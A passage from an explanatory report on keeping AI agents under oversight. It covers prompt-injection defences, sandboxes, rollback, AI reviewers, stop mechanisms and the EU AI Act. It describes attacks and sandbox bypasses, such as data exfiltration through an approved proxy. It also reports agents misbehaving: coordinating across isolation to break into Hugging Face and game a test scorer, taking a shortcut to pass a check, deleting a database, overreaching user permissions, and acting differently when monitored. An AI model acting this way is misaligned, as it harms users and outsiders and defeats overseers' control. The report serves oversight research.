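| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate instructions and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

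CaMeL also made agents complete fewer tasks. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

With the strongest models, CaMeL users would lose more than one task in eight to prevent attacks that succeeded at most 1.5 percent of the time in the benchmark. Real attacks may succeed more often, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance and real attackers can keep adjusting theirs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* cites another test in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its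 responses. CaMeL is probably worth using for an agent that handles payments or medical records and reads messages from strangers, but probably not for one that organizes a private music collection.

Some of the design's drawbacks come from having to plan before seeing the data. The planning model needs the format of a tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add it to the tool descriptions. Some requests hardly fit the design. For example, if the user tells the agent to do whatever Alice asks in her email, the planner can't work out the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email.

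### Checking where data came from as the agent works

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent read whatever it needs, but checks where the data came from when the agent tries to act. The software records everything the agent receives from its tools in database tables. Each new tool call must satisfy rules about which records its details may come from.

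In one example, a customer asks a shopping agent to buy the same shirt again. The agent finds the shirt in the order history, puts it in the basket, and opens the customer's email to get a verification code. One of the emails is an advertisement with an instruction to buy diet pills. Buying the pills would use the same tool and the same format of product number as buying the shirt, so a rule that checks only those two things would allow both. A data-flow rule blocks the pills by requiring the product number to come from the order history.

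The software then tells the agent which rule it broke and where it can find acceptable data. The researchers compared this response to a blocked action with two others on AgentDyn, a benchmark with harder tasks than AgentDojo. Successful attacks fell to about zero with all three. Ending the task at the first violation cut the share of completed tasks by 36.2 percentage points compared with no defence, and a generic warning cut it by 10.5 points. The specific explanation raised it by 6.5 points, probably because it also corrected some of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

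With these explanations, the agent completed 61 percent of its tasks and no attacks succeeded. The researchers ran nine other defences on the same benchmark, and none combined a high completion rate with a low rate of successful attacks. CaMeL and Progent both blocked most attacks, but agents using them completed few tasks, so Progent's small effect on task completion in AgentDojo may not carry over to harder work.

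This is the strongest of the three results, but the comparison probably favours the new method. A model wrote the data-flow rules for each task using examples from the same benchmark, and the researchers checked the rules by hand against the benchmark's requirements. Few companies could do that for every request. Some AgentDyn attacks also put the planted instruction in the same document as information the agent needs, so the software can't tell the two apart by the document's origin. For those attacks, it uses a language model to check whether the text contains instructions for the agent, and that model can be wrong. Across four benchmarks and five models, between 0.2 and 14 percent of attacks still succeeded on average.

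Data-flow rules can also miss reworded information. One of the researchers' rules searches an agent's answer for a patient's social security number, to stop the agent from revealing it to the wrong person. An agent could get past a simple text search by leaving out the hyphens or spelling out the digits. The shop's owner would have the same problem if an agent described an address as "the blue house opposite the school".

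The shop could avoid most of this by replacing the email tool with a narrower one. The agent would choose an order and a standard message, and the shop's software would fill in the details from that order and send the message to the customer who placed it. The agent couldn't leak another customer's address, because it would no longer write the text. It also couldn't answer unusual questions, so the owner would have to.

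All three papers mainly test whether an outsider can take control of an agent or trick it into leaking data. They deal much less with agents that cause harm on their own, as the one at PocketOS did. Nobody had planted an instruction in that case, and a planning model could have included deleting the volume in its program as a sensible step. Progent might have blocked the deletion if its rules had limited the agent to the staging environment, but someone would have had to know which volumes belonged to that environment.

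### Sandboxes around working agents

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. Inside it, commands can change files only in the agent's working folder and can connect only to approved internet addresses, through a proxy outside the sandbox.

Limits on an agent's internet access and limits on its file access depend on each other. An agent with free access to the internet could send out any private key it can read. An agent with free access to files could change the system to escape the sandbox, and then use the internet anyway.

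The computer's operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program that a command starts. They still hold when a command is written in a way that gets past text-based rules. However, according to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the sandbox doesn't cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files, so administrators have to write ordinary permission rules for it. Users can also widen some of the sandbox's file limits.

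Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent, so a session that would have shown 50 prompts would now show eight. This might make the remaining prompts more effective, since the paid testers became less careful as a session went on. But Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful actions the sandbox has prevented, so the 84 percent is a better measure of convenience than of safety.

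In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending its contents to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, checking outside data for planted instructions would not have helped. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would work in such a case.

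Those limits have failed too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. A proxy let the agent contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's, which it needed to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

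Approving an address therefore means approving everything that anyone can do there. As in the shop example, the problem came from combining two allowed actions, reading the user's files and contacting Anthropic. The fault was in the proxy, which Anthropic had written itself, while the standard isolation software underneath worked. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests with that session's temporary credential.

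Isolating an agent in a sandbox may also cost defenders some of their ability to watch and stop it. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the event logs that Anthropic offers instead arrive only after the agent has acted.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The sandboxes in these examples each hold one agent. Isolation failed on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

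The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that flaws in the test had made impossible, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR found less evidence that they were trying to steal the answers. Some recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and a small part of the activity was missing from its data, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The main finding doesn't depend on them: the agents it studied achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A trial showing that the sandbox could contain a single agent would not have predicted this. Limits on each agent also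 add up. If each of 1,200 agents can send ten requests a minute, an outside company may receive 12,000 a minute.

More than two days passed between the first message and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. As in the UK institute's tests that same month, people would have had time to step in before outsiders were affected.

### How wide should the envelope be?

A narrow envelope is easy to check. The shop's owner can read ten rules and think about how each might go wrong, and Progent's solver can prove that one list of rules allows no more than another. An envelope that lets the agent run any command is almost impossible to check, because the agent can write new programs and run them. What happens within that envelope depends on the agent's own judgement, so a person who approves the envelope is mostly approving that judgement.

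Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, call this the central problem in designing software around agents. They propose a "behavioral envelope", a written specification of which agents, tools and data an application may use, how they may interact, and where a person must give permission. Other software enforces it. They want to limit the agents without reducing them to a fixed sequence of steps, since a company that only needs one could use an ordinary program.

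Slightly looser limits that users keep in place may protect them better than strict limits they abandon. An agent that keeps running into its limits will keep asking its user to widen them, and users who get tired of this write broad rules or turn the prompts off, as many Claude Code users have done.

Holding only the final step for approval avoids much of this problem. The shop's agent could freely redesign a copy of the website, but the owner would have to approve "publish", the action that replaces the live version. The owner would then review the finished pages instead of hundreds of separate edits. This suits programming, writing and design, where the work can stay private until somebody accepts it. Narrow tools and caps are better for answering customers and making refunds, which affect other people immediately.

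Some work is too unpredictable for either approach. An agent that investigates why a live payment system failed may need to read unfamiliar logs, change settings and restart programs, and nobody can list the right steps before knowing the cause. The owner can block its access to the backups, give it a credential for only one server and cap the number of restarts. These limits restrict how far a mistake can spread, but they can't block a bad repair without also blocking a good one that uses the same commands.

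## Can audit, undoing and AI reviewers catch what the limits miss?

If an agent's limits allow a bad repair, someone has to catch it in time or undo it afterwards. In *GoEX*, an early case for undoing, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people should often let an agent act and then judge the outcome, because an outcome is easier to judge than the code that produces it. For example, a person can see at a glance that a chart has the wrong labels, but might need much longer to find the mistake in the program that drew it.

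Letting an agent act before a human reviews the action is sensible only if a bad outcome won't do much harm. Patil and colleagues therefore designed GoEX, software that carries out the actions a language model requests, around two safeguards. The first is an undo function, which might save a copy of an email before the agent deletes it. The second, for actions that can't be undone, limits the damage by restricting what the agent can access. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

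One of their examples of undoing is deleting a Slack message that the agent shouldn't have sent. This works until somebody reads the message.

### Which actions can anyone undo?

An action is reversible if someone can put things back as they were. It is compensable if someone can only make up for it, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge after the customer has been short of money for a week. It is final if neither is possible, as when an agent sends a patient's medical history to a stranger.

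*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a strict test for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. The deletion at PocketOS failed this test because only Railway could recover the volume.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. Of the 203 tools that do more than read information, 115 (57 percent) ended up in the least reversible class. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible, but both figures could be right because agents may rarely use those tools. The labels are drafts. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, the reviewer agreed with the draft on only 75 and judged the action harder to undo on 67 of the other 73. A company that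 sorted its own tools would probably have similar disagreements.

Undoing an agent's mistake can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change the same file, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later changes too. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's edit worked when the two sets of changes were in different paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. A late audit is therefore less useful even when the file is fully recoverable, because colleagues may have built on the mistake in the meantime.

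### Agents that can go back

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves an agent's files and its context, meaning the text the model is working from, each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point to return to. The software then restores the files and context from that point and adds a note from the agent about what it tried and what went wrong.

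The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 percent of them when it could only continue from where it was, and 87.8 percent when it could go back. In one task, a smaller model used a wrong setting that overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. It tried to recreate the files without rewinding but couldn't reproduce their contents, whereas rewinding let it recover the originals and keep its good work from before the mistake.

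Undoing an agent's work has to restore both its files and its context. When the researchers rewound only the context, the success rate fell to 43.9 percent, which was worse than not rewinding. The agent then had no memory of changes that were still in its files.

These results show that rewinding makes agents better at their work. They are weaker evidence that it makes agents safer, because an automatic checker alerted the agent whenever a requirement was still unmet. Without such alerts, an agent that has deleted the wrong thing and believes it has succeeded has no reason to rewind. AgentRewind also restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it can't recall an email or cancel an order. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the general point that software can always cut back an agent's context, but whether anyone can reverse a change to the outside world depends on the action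 that caused it.

Other systems try to reverse outside effects as well. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of what its agents have done, and a separate "undo agent" works back through it. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before the action, so a person can review them before approving it. This seems useful, because a reviewer would learn a lot from seeing that a proposed deletion has no recovery steps.

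Few systems can do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term memories, found that rollback was the rarest capability. Such an agent might save a false bank account number from a fraudulent email and send payments to it for weeks. Deleting the record wouldn't recover the money. Most of the surveyed systems also don't record which actions depended on which memory, so the owner couldn't easily tell which payments to try to recover.

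### Holding an action before it becomes final

Software can also delay an action until the rest of the task has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Their software, Atomix, makes the three reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

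The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because something else in the task had failed or changed, and 500 that should have. Every method delivered all the valid emails, but they differed greatly on the invalid ones:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a saved point and retry | 200 |
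| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none, but only after the researchers wrote extra code just for the email tool. The last row shows how much depends on the labels. Someone has to tell Atomix which actions are final, and Waghmare and Sufi's review suggests that people will often get this wrong or disagree. A sensible default is to treat any unlabelled action as final, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does.

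Atomix doesn't check whether an email should be sent. If the agent addressed the confirmation to the wrong customer, the email would go out as soon as the bookings were complete. It also can't guarantee that two final actions happen together. If it sends a payment and the email that follows fails, the payment will still have gone through.

A timed hold covers some of the mistakes that Atomix doesn't look for. Keeping every outgoing email for ten minutes makes it reversible for those ten minutes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains why more monitoring can't replace such a delay. It treats an irreversible action as an event that takes no time at all, and so leaves no time to react. If such actions occur at random at a constant rate Λ, the probability of at least one in a period T is

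1 − e^(−ΛT)

Suppose an agent sends a disastrous email once in every 1,000 hours of work on average. Over 30 days of continuous running (720 hours), the probability of at least one is about 51 percent. The formula assumes that monitoring doesn't affect Λ, the expected number of disastrous emails, so watching the agent more closely doesn't change this probability. That conclusion only restates the assumption, but the assumption is reasonable for a monitor that sees an email only after it has been sent. If a ten-minute hold lets someone catch 80 percent of the disastrous emails, Λ falls by 80 percent and the probability falls to about 13 percent.

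The hold is useless if nobody checks the queue. It also suits some messages better than others. Few people would notice that a newsletter was ten minutes late, but a login code might expire before it arrived.

### What people find when they check agents' work

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a team of biologists and computer scientists who checked agents unusually closely. The team, in a computational biology laboratory, was testing whether agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

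In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the test. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent reached its answer. An auditor who checked only results would have approved the work, even though the same shortcut might have given a badly wrong answer with a different fly.

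Checking an agent's method takes much longer than checking its answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Reading a summary from the agents would be quicker, but Passi and Singh warn against relying on one.

Passi and Singh recommend that people monitoring an agent while it works see a few informative signs rather than everything. The laboratory's lead researcher used a simple graph of a fly's left and right legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't rise and fall in opposition, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graph could still look plausible if an agent shifted every label by one video frame, which could happen when it moved data between a programming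 language that numbers frames from zero and another that starts at one.

The team examined the agents' work after each run rather than watching the agents continuously, so their experience is good evidence of what a useful warning sign looks like, but not of whether a person could spot one and react while an agent was working.

Passi and Singh use "steering" for the instructions and limits people give an agent before it starts. The team disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. Short instructions let the agent choose the method, and it might choose badly. Long instructions take up the scientist's time and could do most of the agent's reasoning for it, making it look more capable than it is. In one small experiment, long instructions led to slightly better results than short ones but made the agent more expensive to run.

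The study examines a small group in detail and doesn't estimate how often such errors happen. Most users have less time and expertise than these scientists, who were checking agents as a research project. If the scientists had to reconstruct an agent's steps to find a serious error, an office worker glancing at a finished spreadsheet will probably miss similar ones.

### How AI reviewers work

An AI reviewer can check far more actions than a person can. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks actions before they happen. Some actions skip this check because they change nothing or are easy to undo, including reading files and editing those in the project folder. Most other actions, such as running commands and contacting websites, go through two stages. First, a fast filter gives only a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action,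 the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The reviewer sees what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and found that the reviewer did worse when it saw them. Anthropic also removed the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

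Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces interruptions but lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. It could also be higher, because the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, not overreach that nobody noticed.

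Suppose again that the group of agents carries out 2,000 actions an hour and that one in a thousand is harmful. With these error rates, the reviewer would block about eight harmless actions an hour and fewer than two harmful ones, so most of its blocks would be mistaken. Mistaken blocks matter less here than in a defence that disconnects people's computers, because a blocked agent usually tries another approach. But the reviewer would still miss about eight harmful actions a day.

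False alarms can do more harm with a different reviewer. When Zhuang and colleagues had another model check each of GPT-5.4's actions and reject any it flagged as unsafe, the agent did much worse on their engineering tasks than without a reviewer.

### Are AI reviewers better than people?

Anthropic also ran a later version of its reviewer on the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. The reviewer blocked 89 percent of them, compared with 13.6 percent for the testers, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

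Anthropic then had a model grade the harm in each real session that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the AI reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

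The reviewer did fairly well against deliberate attacks too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it, shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, and kept others back to test the improved version. The share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its agents with planted instructions succeeded when the reviewer was on. However, only about 0.09 percent succeeded when it was off, so the agents resisted almost all such attempts without the reviewer. A reviewer made a clearer difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with Codex's automatic review.

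Harder tests can give much worse results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the user had permitted. The reviewer failed to stop 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped, often because the agent made the change by editing a file, which skips the check. The scenarios were ambiguous by design, so this isn't the miss rate to expect in ordinary work, but it does show that skipping the check for easily restored files is risky when another system acts on those files, because restoring a configuration file won't undo what a server did after reading it.

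Some models behave differently when they detect a test or a monitor, so a reviewer's test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. That is reasonable if the reviewer has time and knows the system, unlike the paid testers, who were working on somebody else's code.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A reviewer is most useful when it catches the errors that the agent actually makes. Ghanem measures this with a ratio, ρ, which compares how often errors escape with how often they would escape if the agent and the reviewer failed independently:

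share of tasks with an undetected error = agent's error rate × reviewer's miss rate × ρ

If the agent makes an error in 10 percent of tasks and the reviewer misses 20 percent of errors, 2 percent of tasks will have an undetected error when ρ is 1, and 6 percent will when ρ is 3.

The reviewer's miss rate in this formula comes from errors that someone else planted. A company could therefore test its reviewer, find that it misses only 20 percent of errors, and still be badly wrong about how many of the agent's own errors it will miss. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks are hard for both models:

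| | Tasks | Agent's errors | Errors the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 30 | 4 |
| Hard | 100 | 70 | 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |

The reviewer misses 80 percent of errors in the hard tasks and about 13 percent in the easy ones. If the company planted one error in every task, the reviewer would miss 80 in the hard tasks and 120 in the easy ones, or 20 percent of all planted errors. The reviewer misses a larger share of the agent's own errors, 60 percent, because most of them are in the hard tasks.

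Anthropic's test results allow a rough comparison of this kind. Its reviewer missed 17 percent of real overreach by agents and 5.7 percent of artificial data leaks, a ratio of about 3. This ratio doesn't properly measure ρ, because the two sets contain different kinds of action, and real overreach may be harder for any reviewer to recognise. But Anthropic's description of the misses suggests that the reviewer and the agent share a weakness. The reviewer usually recognised that an action was dangerous, then wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent had presumably made the same mistake.

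People and models can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the AI reviewer blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Having both check every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People who saw only a few difficult cases might do better, but a second check adds less than its success rate suggests.

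Ghanem cites several studies of correlated errors between models. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 programs from one specification, using 23 models. The programs often failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern across 224 problems and 12 models.

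Using different models helped in both 2026 studies. In Ron and colleagues' study, the average number of failures fell from about 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority vote. Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs and got less than half the improvement they would have seen if the programs had failed independently. Both studies concern programs written from a specification, so they don't directly measure how well one model reviews another's actions.

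Buying the reviewer from a different vendor may not be enough, because vendors train their models on much of the same public data. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ for each kind of error and remeasuring it whenever either model changes. This would be a lot of work for a customer whose vendor updates its models every month, and few customers could do it alone.

Fixed checks are a better source of independence where they exist. A program that tests whether a backup exists before allowing a deletion gives the same result however convincing the agent's reasoning is. But it can't determine whether the user wanted the deletion, so combining a fixed check with an AI reviewer is more useful than using two similar AI reviewers.

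Reviewing gets harder when agents delegate work to each other. In Claude Code, the main agent can assign part of a task to another agent, which treats the assignment as though the user had written it. A reviewer that saw only the second agent's work would therefore treat everything as authorised by the user. Anthropic's reviewer checks the assignment before the second agent starts and can block it. It also checks the second agent's full record of actions at the end, but can then only add a warning to the results because the actions have already happened.

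### Could auditing a sample beat approving everything?

Ghanem hypothesizes that, at high volume, auditing a sample of bounded actions catches more errors than requiring approval for every action. Ghanem says this would be refuted if approval caught the same share of errors as volume rose. Anthropic's testers caught fewer errors as sessions went on, but this doesn't show that an audit would catch more, and no experiment has compared the two methods on the same actions.

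Comparing methods by how many errors they catch also ignores when they catch them. A person who refuses a bad payment prevents it, while an auditor who finds it a day later may only be able to ask for the money back. The comparison is fairest for reversible actions, which are the ones Ghanem proposes to audit.

An AI reviewer changes what people should audit. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the reviewer stops 83 percent of those, about one in 5,900 of the actions it allows will be harmful. An auditor would need to check more than 17,000 randomly chosen allowed actions for a 95 percent chance of finding a harmful one.

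An auditor would work much more efficiently by reading the actions that the fast filter flagged but the second stage allowed. At the rates Anthropic reported, these would make up about 8 percent of all actions but include about 60 percent of the harmful ones that got through. Harmful actions would be about 18 times as common there as among the actions that neither stage flagged. These figures are rough because they depend on 52 real cases, but disagreement between two checks is usually a good place to look. The auditor should still read some of the remaining actions, because those include the harmful ones that both stages missed.

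### How quickly can someone stop an agent?

If an audit or an alarm shows that an agent is still causing harm, someone has to stop the agent before anyone undoes its individual actions. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent and who may cancel its passwords and keys. If only the engineer who set up the agent can do this, the organisation has no effective way to stop it while that engineer is asleep.

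The time needed to halt an agent includes noticing the problem, deciding to act, reaching the controls and waiting for them to take effect. If this takes ten minutes, an agent that performs 50 actions a minute will perform another 500 before it stops. A faster stop button won't help much if most of that time is spent noticing the problem. At the UK AI Security Institute, some agents had acted against outsiders before anyone received an alert.

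Software can stop an agent automatically in some cases. If Anthropic's reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code pauses and asks the user what to do. If it is running without a user, it shuts down. Three blocks in a row are a good sign that the agent is stuck or keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. The limit of 20 is less informative in long sessions, because with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a well-behaved agent would reach it after about 5,000 actions on average.

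Ghanem argues that the mechanism that halts a system should be separate from the models it might have to stop. An attacker who has compromised a model may also have compromised every check that depends on it. A simple program could monitor for signs of trouble, such as an unusual number of deletions, and cut off the agent's access without relying on a model. A person would still have to choose the thresholds and take responsibility for them.

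Stopping the model may not stop everything it started. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to shut down programs on about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The reviewer caught the commands before they ran. If it hadn't, ending the agent's session might have left the deletions in the queue. A proper halt would also cancel waiting commands, withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any other agents it had given work to.

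Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause new problems. An agent stopped while moving customer records between databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. Atomix discards the actions it is still holding, reverses the earlier ones where it can, and reports to the operator any it couldn't reverse. Without a system like this, the person who stops the agent needs to know how to finish or undo its work by hand.

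Ghanem therefore wants organisations to practise halting their systems, record how long it takes, and compare this with how quickly those systems could do serious harm. A useful drill would take place while the agent is working on a realistic task, and would involve whoever is on duty rather than the person who knows the system best. It should continue until the affected services work normally again.

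## Who answers for an action that nobody reviewed?

Some agents will cause harm despite limits, reviewers and practised shutdowns, and the people harmed will want to know who is responsible. If a person approved each action, that person is an obvious candidate. With an action envelope, the important decisions were made earlier, and may have been made by people at several companies. A law on human oversight could forbid action envelopes by requiring a person to approve every action. The EU's AI Act, the broadest such law, mostly doesn't require this.

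### What Article 14 requires

Most of the requirements in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and safety components of products that the EU already regulates. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out.

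The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The substitutes for approval provide some of them better than others:

| The overseer must be able to | How the substitutes help |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Trials show some of its limits, but monitoring has to happen while it runs |
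| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Planted faults can measure this tendency |
| Interpret its output correctly | A good record shows the evidence behind each action |
| Decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Rollback works for reversible actions, while others need a hold |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | This needs a working stop mechanism, which an audit can't replace |

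The article lists abilities an overseer must have, such as overriding a decision, but it doesn't say that each decision has to wait for the overseer's consent.

The one exception covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Since the lawmakers required approval of individual decisions here, the lack of such a requirement in the rest of the article looks deliberate.

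None of this applies yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt report in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 won't cover many agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, but not ordinary coding agents. An agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would therefore probably not be covered, although it did far more damage than many high-risk systems will.

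### When does the oversight have to happen?

Legal writers disagree about whether Article 14 calls for retrospective, real-time or continuous oversight. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects 400 applicants overnight. Under the retrospective reading, a recruiter could check the rejections in the morning and reinstate anyone wrongly rejected. Under the real-time reading, someone would have to be able to stop the agent during the night, perhaps after an alarm. Under the continuous reading, someone would have to watch the agent all night.

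Each side can cite the article. It mentions reversing an output, which happens afterwards. It also requires that overseers have a way to interrupt the system and that oversight be possible while the system is in use. And it calls for overseers to "duly monitor" the system's operation, which could mean watching without a break.

The real-time reading fits the text best. A person who sees only yesterday's log can't interrupt the actions it records, so limits and a later audit are unlikely to be enough by themselves. Constant watching seems too strict to require of every high-risk system, since the article requires proportionate measures. It would also rely on attention that, according to Bainbridge, people can keep up for only about half an hour. A deployer that combines enforced limits, live alarms, a tested stop mechanism and an audit can reasonably argue that it complies.

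That case is weakest for an irreversible action that is over within a second. The provider could argue that people can still override the system by switching it off or narrowing its limits. A critic would answer that the overseer must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", including this one. Since the article's purpose is to prevent or minimise harm, the safest course is to hold irreversible actions whenever waiting would do little harm. The article doesn't cover cases where waiting is also dangerous.

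Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. This is a serious problem for agents with long-term memories, because the system people oversee in June may no longer behave like the one the provider assessed in January. Gardhouse and colleagues go further and consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

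### The overseer who takes the blame

The legal scholar Melanie Fink warns that a human overseer may be blamed for failures that no one could have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The person in this position takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

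A company might assign one employee to watch a group of agents that takes 2,000 actions an hour. The employee would have 1.8 seconds for each action. If a harmful one got through, the company could truthfully say that a trained person with a stop button had been on duty.

The AI Act offers overseers some protection. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If an overseer had no realistic chance of noticing the harmful action, the deployer could hardly claim to have given enough support. Article 14 is less helpful where it asks overseers to remain aware of automation bias, because training and instructions didn't prevent that bias in the experiments Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

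A fair judgment of a reviewer who missed an error would consider how often competent people in the same position would have caught it. In Anthropic's experiment, 86 percent of paid testers failed to refuse an obviously dangerous command. When most people fail at a task, it makes little sense to treat one person's failure as carelessness. The organisation that relied on the approval prompt is more to blame, particularly if it had seen figures like these.

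### What the US weapons directive requires

The US military does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a colonel who said in 2021 that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle, and calls this claim "simply wrong".

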